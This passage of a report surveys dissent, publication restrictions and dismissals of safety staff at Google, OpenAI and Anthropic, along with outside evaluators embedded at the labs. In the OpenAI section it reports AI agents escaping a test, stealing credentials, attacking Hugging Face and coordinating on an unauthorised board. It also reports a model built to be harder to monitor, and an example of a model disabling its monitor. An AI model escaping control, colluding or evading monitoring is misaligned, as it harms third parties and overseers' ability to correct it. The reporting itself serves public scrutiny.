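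Lawyers may have good reason to read a paper about location data, but at least one request at Google concerned tone. Shortly before a study of content recommendation came out, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from real challenges. Google declined to comment on the report. An employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads" (reprinted in HOLO's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, 2021). Search and advertising earn most of Google's money, so the remark suggests a commercial motive, but it is one person's impression.

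### Mitchell's dismissal and the promised changes

Mitchell thought that sexism and racism at Google had contributed to Gebru's removal. According to Simonite's sources inside the company, she wrote a script to retrieve notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, citing "multiple violations of our code of conduct, as well as of our security policies", including the "exfiltration" of confidential documents.

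Both accounts could be accurate, because someone collecting evidence of mistreatment may break a genuine security rule. The dismissal is documented, but it is only alleged that Google was punishing her for supporting Gebru. Knowing how Google treated other employees who had copied large numbers of files would help settle whether it was, but Google has not published this information. OpenAI later cited similar concerns about the handling of information when it dismissed safety staff.

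At a meeting that month, Google's research executives promised staff to make paper reviews smoother and more consistent by mid-2021. Reuters reported from a recording of the meeting that teams were trying out a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, and that most papers would need no additional vetting. An author could learn about objections through such a questionnaire before finishing the work, but could not use it to overturn a refusal.

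### Stricter rules at DeepMind

Google merged its Brain laboratory with DeepMind in 2023, and competition soon made publication harder. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy at DeepMind, citing seven of its current and former scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). DeepMind could hold back papers with strategic value for six months.

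Protecting trade secrets explains that delay well. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design OpenAI built its GPT models on. "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," a researcher said, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. DeepMind was not unusual by then, since Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies generally withholding research they would once have shared.

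Scientists said that DeepMind had also held back comparisons in which its Gemini models did badly, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Secrecy doesn't explain those refusals, because anyone with access to two public models can compare them. DeepMind reportedly also blocked some papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid appearing hostile. Those systems included OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A responsible researcher might tell OpenAI privately and wait for a fix before publishing, but that would justify only a delay, not a permanent refusal.

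DeepMind replied that it still shared a great deal of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. None of the reports includes the blocked papers, so outsiders can't judge their quality.

Refusing researchers permission to publish can also make it harder for them to leave. One called a ban on publishing "a career killer", because scientists use papers to show other employers what they can do. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes senior DeepMind researchers whose contracts require them to spend up to a year on paid leave before joining a rival. They keep their salary, unlike the OpenAI staff who risked losing vested equity, but a year is a long time in this field. Even so, several researchers left for competitors in August 2026. Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that the causes included large cash offers,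 low morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

In November 2026, a dispute arose over what Google DeepMind staff could say after leaving. The *Washington Post* reviewed a London employee's contract that banned criticism of Google even after the job ended. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that staff began checking their own contracts after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over military work, told the BBC that she was ignoring hers. Google answered that it did not enforce the ban against former employees and had already removed it from new employees' contracts. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that staff wanted the clause removed from existing contracts too. Their request is reasonable, because Google would lose nothing by deleting a clause it does not enforce, and the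 clause may still frighten someone who cannot afford a lawsuit.

In August 2026 Google also began moving its AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles legal and policy matters. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team would lose access and independence. No effect on the team's findings has been documented. A fall in the number of reports that criticise Google's own products would be one sign of such an effect.

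### Publishing at OpenAI

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until October 2024, also complained about publication limits, but much more mildly than Gebru. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write several versions of the policy, but "the constraints have become too much". He also left because he wanted to be less biased, and he could not say which reason mattered most. He still recommended OpenAI as a place to work. These concessions make him credible, but his complaint was about the accumulated burden of review, and he did not accuse OpenAI of burying a particular result.

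When OpenAI broke up Brundage's team, its economists moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left in September 2025. According to sources who spoke to *Wired*, he wrote in a farewell message that the group was caught between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* repeats the sources' accusation that OpenAI had held back work on the harm AI might do to the economy, and says at least one other member of the team had left.

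OpenAI told *Wired* that the team did rigorous work to help the public and policymakers understand AI's effects. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, had told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI was releasing the technology, it was also responsible for outcomes and should build solutions as well as publish on problems. That policy is sensible for a company as a whole, but an economist may measure a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

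An estimate of job losses reveals little about how to build a model, so protecting trade secrets is an unlikely motive for restricting its publication. Concern about quality is more plausible, since employment forecasts are often wrong. But if quality were the concern, OpenAI would hold optimistic forecasts to the same standard.

OpenAI has since published some uncomfortable material, so it does not suppress all bad news. Its 2026 policy paper warned that AI could damage jobs and tax revenue, as eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once* reported, and its economists list layoffs among their subjects in OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*. But about three dozen researchers wrote the policy paper with the policy team, according to The Deep View's *Inside OpenAI's case for an AI New Deal*, and Cunningham had objected to this mixture of research and advocacy.

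How a result is presented can matter as much as whether it is published. In April 2026 OpenAI's economists found that 18 per cent of American jobs were at relatively high risk of elimination in the near term. Morningstar reported this as "just 18%" and presented it as an answer to gloomier forecasts. That is almost 29 million jobs, based on a US workforce of roughly 160 million employed people. However, the economists added that among those jobs, reorganisation or growth was more likely than outright losses.

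Selective publication can mislead readers even when every published study is sound. If a company's economists complete fifty reassuring studies and fifty alarming ones, and it publishes forty-five of the reassuring studies and fifteen of the alarming ones, three-quarters of the published studies will be reassuring. Nobody has shown that OpenAI does this. To find out, an auditor would need a list of every project the economists began, with its results and the reason for each decision not to publish. Even that list would omit studies the economists never started because they expected a refusal, which is a form of organisational silence.

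Speaking up did not end Cunningham's career. He moved to METR, whose page *Tom Cunningham* lists him as a member of the technical staff.

### Suppression without a high-demand group

Google punished a challenge to its authority, one of Enroth's traits, when it ended Gebru's job after she disputed a decision and asked who had made it. Its treatment of her showed few of the other traits. No leader claimed special insight, and nobody required her to agree that the paper was bad. Hundreds of employees protested publicly within days. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, criticised Google's contract with the Pentagon in 2026 under his own name while he worked there. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that about 1,200 of DeepMind's London staff will soon vote on a union whose organisers want the right to refuse some projects on ethical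 grounds. The other traits appear mainly in DeepMind's terms for departing staff, which include lifetime bans on criticism and long periods of paid leave.

A firm can therefore suppress a finding without controlling its employees' beliefs or private lives. Gebru could think what she liked about language models and argue about them at work, and Google objected only when she tried to publish with its name attached. A review committee may even be harder to challenge than a domineering pastor. Don Barnett's elders knew who had overruled them, but Gebru did not know who had objected to her paper, so she titled her reply "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google".

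Google failed to suppress the paper partly because some of its authors worked elsewhere. One of them, Bender, gave MIT Technology Review (2020) a copy within days of Gebru's departure, and the dispute made the paper famous. If all the authors had been Google employees, they would have had to defy the company to share the paper with outsiders.

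## Safety staff dismissed by OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

Safety staff at AI developers work with outsiders who test models, comment on drafts and investigate accidents, and their employer can dismiss them if it thinks they shared something they shouldn't have. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, accusing him of leaking. It later dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, accusing her of sex discrimination, which she denies. In October 2026 it dismissed three members of its safety staff for mishandling information. All five had raised concerns about safety, so critics suspect retaliation.

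### Aschenbrenner's security memo

Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or the methods behind them. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that colleagues and some leaders had mostly found the memo helpful. After a serious security incident, he also sent it to a few board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so.

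OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 "over alleged leaks", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had shown to three outside researchers for feedback. He said that people at OpenAI did this all the time, and that he had first removed a reference to a planned computing cluster. By his account, when he asked what else was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He considered the line harmless because OpenAI had publicly given the Superalignment team a four-year goal.

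Before the dismissal, he said, a company lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company, what he had been doing during the board crisis, and whether the government should be involved in building advanced AI. He was one of the few who had not signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. A leak investigator has some reason to ask about motives, but an employee's opinion on government involvement has no bearing on whether a document was confidential. Such questions come close to a loyalty test if a wrong answer can cost someone his job. No recording or notes of the interview have appeared, so his account of the questioning remains an allegation.

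If OpenAI did warn Aschenbrenner for sending the board a memo criticizing the company's security, that would be more serious than the questions about loyalty. Directors supervise the managers, so sending them such a memo is not a leak. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Neither side has published a dismissal letter, the memo or the brainstorming document. The brainstorming document would be the easiest to check, because three outsiders read it and could say whether it contained anything a competitor would want.

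Aschenbrenner says he turned down nearly a million dollars in equity so that he could speak freely, which makes his account more credible. But he has also benefited from his reputation as an independent forecaster and now runs an investment fund, so he isn't a disinterested witness.

### Beiermeister and adult content

Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president for product policy, and her team wrote the rules on how people may use its products. She lost her job in early 2026. According to the radio station KFGO, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report, she had opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI told the Journal that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

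This case differs from the others because the accusation does not involve information or outsiders. An employer must investigate a discrimination complaint whoever is accused, and it has good reason to keep the file confidential because the colleague who complained also deserves protection. As a result, the public has not seen the complaint, the findings or any written answer from her.

Her dismissal came after she opposed OpenAI's plan for erotica, but that order proves little about the cause. Her opposition is a more likely explanation if she was the only senior person who fought the plan than if forty people disliked it and thirty-nine of them kept their jobs. It would also help to know whether the colleague complained before or after her opposition became known. Even a justified complaint would not rule out retaliation, because managers sometimes pursue a complaint against a critic that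 they would have dropped against a friend. Only records of how OpenAI treated other executives who faced similar complaints could show whether that happened here. Without those records, the case is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats dissent.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The third dispute grew out of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a swarm of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from an OpenAI test and used stolen credentials to break into the site's servers. OpenAI investigated and brought in METR, a nonprofit outside evaluator. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access to their models and the credits to run them.

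Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of their report, in which they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals noted in the text.

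METR's team published its findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The findings embarrassed OpenAI. People had believed that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, but METR's team counted roughly 700 over six days and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*).

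Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI itself defined the period under investigation, 7 to 13 July. Investigators who focus on one week can say little about the months before it. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI questions about an earlier episode, in which agents had hijacked a German website. Outside researchers had suggested that OpenAI knew of it by June, and the senator asked why the company had not disclosed it.

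Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. METR's investigators had six days in an unfamiliar company and needed him to tell them which records existed and how to read them.

### The dismissals of October 2026

About a month after the report came out, OpenAI dismissed Korbak along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the dismissals on 1 October, said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but did not specify the information or name the recipient. None of the outlets that Bot Mutiny reviewed identified the recipient as METR.

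On September 1, the technology site The Information described a design in OpenAI's newest model, Astra, that made the model harder to monitor. Many AI models write out their reasoning in words before they act, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating. A model that does more of its reasoning in internal calculations leaves less to read. The senator's letter cited OpenAI's acknowledgement that Astra would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on this problem, so some people suspected them of leaking to The Information.

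All three had also publicly criticized OpenAI. About three weeks before he lost his job, Korbak wrote that he was "very happy that I'm allowed to say" he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. The post can support either side, because it shows that OpenAI tolerated criticism in September and that Korbak was a visible critic.

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny being the source for The Information's article and say it damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but say nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them. Apart from these denials, each has a different story.

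Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says the company gave its reason only orally, and that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." This answers a charge that he should not have spoken to METR at all, but not the narrower charge that he told METR something he should have withheld or used the wrong channel.

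On the narrower charge, the letter says that OpenAI was writing its policies during the investigation, which had no precedent, and that Korbak "made every effort to act within OpenAI's policies as they then stood". If that is right, he may have broken a rule that was unclear at the time or that OpenAI adopted later. Comparing his messages to METR with any written instructions he had would probably settle the charge.

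Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, senior leaders supported the work, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Removing those details suggests good faith, but it also means he decided for himself what was sensitive, as Aschenbrenner had done with his brainstorming document in 2023. OpenAI may have disagreed with some of his choices, but it has not said so.

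Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. She says she asked IT to remove it once she no longer needed it, but IT didn't, and the executive's messages kept arriving among hers. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. Her account would be the easiest to check, because the request to IT, the message to the executive and the record of what she opened should all be dated. Dismissal looks very harsh if the record shows that she opened only one sensitive email, but a record of fifty would contradict her account.

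Wang also warned colleagues that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. The reason she says OpenAI gave her had nothing to do with outsiders, so her case supports the warning only if the email was a pretext.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings were "not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and denied any retaliation. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which implies that it included such sharing. But OpenAI did not directly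 say which policies the researchers had broken, as Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) notes.

No lawsuit over the dismissals has come to light, and the Safety and Security Committee is not known to have answered the letter. The dismissals are therefore documented, but the misconduct and the retaliation are only alleged. The three wrote their letter together, so their agreement doesn't count as independent confirmation. In one statement against their own interest, they wrote that until October people at OpenAI "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". Former members of the churches Enroth studied rarely said their leaders had allowed this. If the three are right, OpenAI changed suddenly in October, and a single change is not yet the lasting pattern that coercive control requires.

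### OpenAI's case for strict rules

A developer will show outsiders less of its unreleased models and private records if it can't control what information leaves the company. If each researcher at OpenAI could decide alone what to give METR, executives would have a reason to keep METR away from the most sensitive systems, which are also the ones that most need checking. So outside evaluation partly depends on employees following the rules about sharing information, including rules they think are too strict.

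A detailed account of how 700 agents broke into a company could help other attackers if it circulated before anyone had fixed the weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that on 22 September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. An employee who passed on such findings early would defeat that arrangement, even if her motives were good.

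OpenAI can also point to the people it did not dismiss. By the three researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, for which Wang had supplied the term "pacing", and most were not dismissed for it. That is decent evidence that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people simply for wanting AI development to go more slowly. It is weaker evidence about the three researchers, because they were much more prominent than the average signer and a company could frighten the other signers by dismissing only a few people.

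The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR. So far it has not, and in November it agreed to give METR further access.

The weak point in OpenAI's defence is that OpenAI hasn't said which rules they broke. Privacy is a fair reason not to publish the details of a personnel file, but it doesn't explain why Korbak should have received the reason for his dismissal only orally, if he did. Privacy also wouldn't stop OpenAI from publishing the rule, or an anonymous example of a breach, so that remaining staff could avoid the same mistake. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. According to the memo, OpenAI agrees with their recommendations.

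### How a vague rule silences careful people

Lawyers say that a rule or penalty has a chilling effect when it discourages people from doing things the rule permits. A driver who knows the speed limit is 50 can drive at 48. If she knows only that the limit is between 30 and 70, and that she will lose her licence for a single offence, she will stay below 30. The uncertainty restricts cautious drivers the most, although they were the least likely to speed.

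Suppose a safety researcher speaks to outside evaluators twenty times a year, always keeps to the rules as she understands them, and thinks each conversation carries a 1 in 200 chance that someone will later call it a breach. Her estimated risk of an accusation over the year is nearly 10 per cent. If she cuts back to five conversations, it falls to about 2.5 per cent, but the evaluators lose fifteen conversations. Nobody will record the loss, because nobody refused her permission.

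Selective enforcement makes this worse for critics. If the researcher believes that managers examine critics' messages more closely than other people's, she might put her own risk at 1 in 50 per conversation. Twenty conversations would give her a one in three chance of trouble within the year. Her contented colleagues face a smaller risk and keep talking to the evaluators, who therefore hear mainly from people who see little wrong. The law may not reassure her either, since METR is not a government agency.

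There is no evidence that OpenAI enforced its rules selectively against Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Nobody has produced a case in which someone the leaders liked did the same thing and kept their job. But the rules can discourage dissent if employees merely think selective enforcement is possible, and they can't rule it out without knowing what the three did. According to the letter, "Everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is" if conduct that was normal last month is now a ground for dismissal.

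OpenAI told staff in a memo that it does not "terminate employees for raising concerns". That promise does not address the harder question of how much confidential information employees may disclose when they raise a concern, and to whom. A researcher who wants to show METR that a safeguard has failed, for example, usually has to describe the safeguard, and that description includes confidential information.

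The allegation that staff are more afraid rests mostly on what former colleagues apparently told the three, and an anonymous staff survey would be better evidence. Two other checks would be inexpensive. OpenAI could give ten safety researchers the same twenty invented disclosures and ask each separately which ones the rules allow. If their answers differ widely, the rules are too vague. To look for selective enforcement, a reviewer from outside the company could read what staff sent to evaluators over the summer of 2026, with the names removed, and mark the breaches. OpenAI could then compare those marks with the list of people it punished.

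### Assessors inside the company

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations that will study its models from the inside, using material that outsiders almost never see.

| Assessor | What it will study | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
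| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

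An invitation proves little unless the visitors may publish findings the host dislikes, and here the terms are fairly good. Apollo Research told its followers that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public an essential part of the agreement. Apollo is sending six people for four months.

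Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. Its staff will spend six weeks with a few models, starting in early December, and will take no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. But *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises a public list of the requests OpenAI approved and declined. The Safety and Security Committee will get the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. This gives the committee information that doesn't pass through Altman, which the old board often lacked.

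The programme is still smaller than the one Altman promised. On 12 September he said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the staff messaging system. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

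Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI deserves credit for credible partners and useful investigations, even though it has not kept Altman's promise. His claim that nobody was forcing the company to act may be too generous, because by his own account OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and was also responding to a similar pledge by Anthropic. He has doubts about Goodfire, whose role looks to him much like contract work. According to reports, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

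On the test of outside criticism, the agreements and METR's August report are evidence against coercive control. A closed organisation would not have let outsiders announce that 700 of its agents had attacked another company, and then asked some of those outsiders back. The restrictions are evidence of control, but most are public, so readers can take them into account.

The agreements offer much less to an employee with a concern. OpenAI approves in advance which employees may speak to Apollo's team, so an approved employee is better off than Korbak was. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantial. NPR reports that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but they would be asking OpenAI. Employees without approval are also the most likely to know something that OpenAI did not think to show the assessors.

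## Anthropic: resignations and open disagreement

Nobody is known to have lost a job at Anthropic for raising a safety concern. When a researcher resigned in September 2026 and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, several of his colleagues publicly agreed with him. Elitism and conformity are more likely weaknesses at Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 to build AI more safely, and many people who join them presumably already believe in that purpose.

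### Jacob Coxon's seven posts

Coxon worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned after three years of this work at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote.

He said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. He also wrote that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press and expressed fear in private. One remedy he raised was a temporary ban on making models more capable.

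The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon did not claim the safety work at either company was fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected the race to make companies cut corners. He also did not say that anyone had silenced him. His resignation is therefore evidence about Anthropic's strategy, but only weak evidence about how the company treats critics.

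He had been at Anthropic for only four months and was not on its safety staff, so he can't have seen much of how it handles safety disputes. But he seems sincere. He left two months before his first shares would have vested, and he also criticised OpenAI while he still owned equity in it. Losing unvested shares is an ordinary cost of leaving a job, unlike the threat to Daniel Kokotajlo's vested equity at OpenAI.

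The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press story *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), published in Fortune. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo counted 169 million views of the first post by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action by that date.

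### Colleagues who agreed in public

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him admitting that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." According to paddo, Marks and a third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

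Nobody has reported that Anthropic penalized any of the three by warning, demoting or dismissing them. When the posts appeared, the company had already filed confidentially, in June, to go public and was reportedly hoping for a valuation of almost $2 trillion. If it were inclined to punish employees for frightening investors, it would have had a strong motive to do so that week.

Even so, team leaders face the least risk when they speak out. If Anthropic had dismissed Hubinger, it would have lost a prominent scientist and drawn more attention to Coxon's story. If a junior engineer lost a good assignment after a similar post, the public might never find out.

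Zvi Mowshowitz was only partly right to call the replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal beliefs they had been hiding once they see that others share them. The bluntness of the September replies seems to have been new, but Anthropic's staff were hardly hiding the belief that AI is dangerous when their chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a letter about it in July. That letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it, including two of Amodei's co-founders, and Anthropic endorsed it within hours (Fortune, 2026).

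Anthropic did not attack Coxon's motives. A spokesperson told City AM (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and wanted a lawful, verifiable way for companies to coordinate the pace at which they release powerful models. Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In the CBS News interview *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that the industry had "lied" about AI's risks for too long. On the test of how a group responds to outside criticism, these answers are evidence against coercive control.

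Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) quotes him as telling the council, "The companies run on a startup mindset." He also thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, whose team tests its models for dangerous abilities. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come after the council speaker's office warned of subpoenas. But Coxon criticised Anthropic under his own name at a public hearing four weeks after leaving, and there is no report that the company tried to stop him.

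### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and planned to study poetry. His resignation letter warned that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* quotes him describing constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".

Sharma's letter did not accuse Anthropic of blocking research, punishing a critic or releasing a model that its own staff thought unsafe, though newspapers covered it alongside resignations from OpenAI and xAI. "Pressures" could mean a manager's threats, a launch deadline or the temptation of a large salary, and only the threats would be coercive.

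The letter is some evidence that a person in charge of safety research found it hard to act on his values at Anthropic. A specific example would have made that evidence much stronger, but confidentiality may have kept him from giving one. Neither he nor Coxon described a loyalty test.

### Severance terms and the reporting channel

Anthropic has also restricted what departing employees could say. In July 2024, after criticism on the forum LessWrong, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged there that the company had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the clauses since 1 June. He also said that it would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed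 one was free to say so.

Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his own agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention it, although Anthropic had since released him from it. For the exit test, the use of these agreements is documented for the period before mid-2024.

Anthropic's non-disparagement clauses were milder than OpenAI's in that, according to McCandlish, they were never tied to vested equity. Still, Anthropic began removing them two weeks after Vox exposed OpenAI's exit contracts. If the clauses conflicted with Anthropic's mission in June 2024, they had also conflicted with it in 2023, so publicity probably prompted the change.

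Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what precautions its models need. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. Staff could also anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees compliance. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation, and reports about the officer's own conduct could go to the board.

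That channel suits an engineer who discovers that her team skipped a required test. It would have been little use to Coxon, who thought the company could follow its policy perfectly and still act recklessly. Jared Kaplan, the officer named that October, was also a co-founder, so anyone who doubted the founders' strategy would have been reporting that doubt to one of them.

Amodei is formally more accountable than most founders because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, can choose a majority of the directors. But no public record shows the trust or the board making him accept a decision he opposed. Anthropic's arrangement has not faced a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023, so it is not yet clear whether it can hold him accountable in practice.

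### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

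The bank comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat better than it is. A bank examiner has legal powers, and the bank can't ask her to leave. METR's employees are there by invitation and can't order Anthropic to change anything, whereas a regulator can.

The effect of the redactions depends on what Anthropic removes. Suppose METR finds that a monitoring system missed nine out of ten attempts by a model to disable it, and explains how the model did it. Removing the explanation would keep other people from copying the method and leave the finding intact. Removing the figure as well would leave only a statement that monitoring "could be improved". Both redactions might look narrow by word count. Readers can judge such a report much better if METR may say where the cuts are and whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

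These terms are still good evidence on the test of outside criticism, and they go further than the terms for OpenAI's assessors. They may also help employees, who could talk to someone independent without resigning or posting on X. That depends on whether staff may approach METR's people without asking a manager first, and on what happens to those who do.

### Anonymous doubts about unreleased models

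In November, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, showed that the disagreement went well beyond a few prominent people. More than two dozen sources said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

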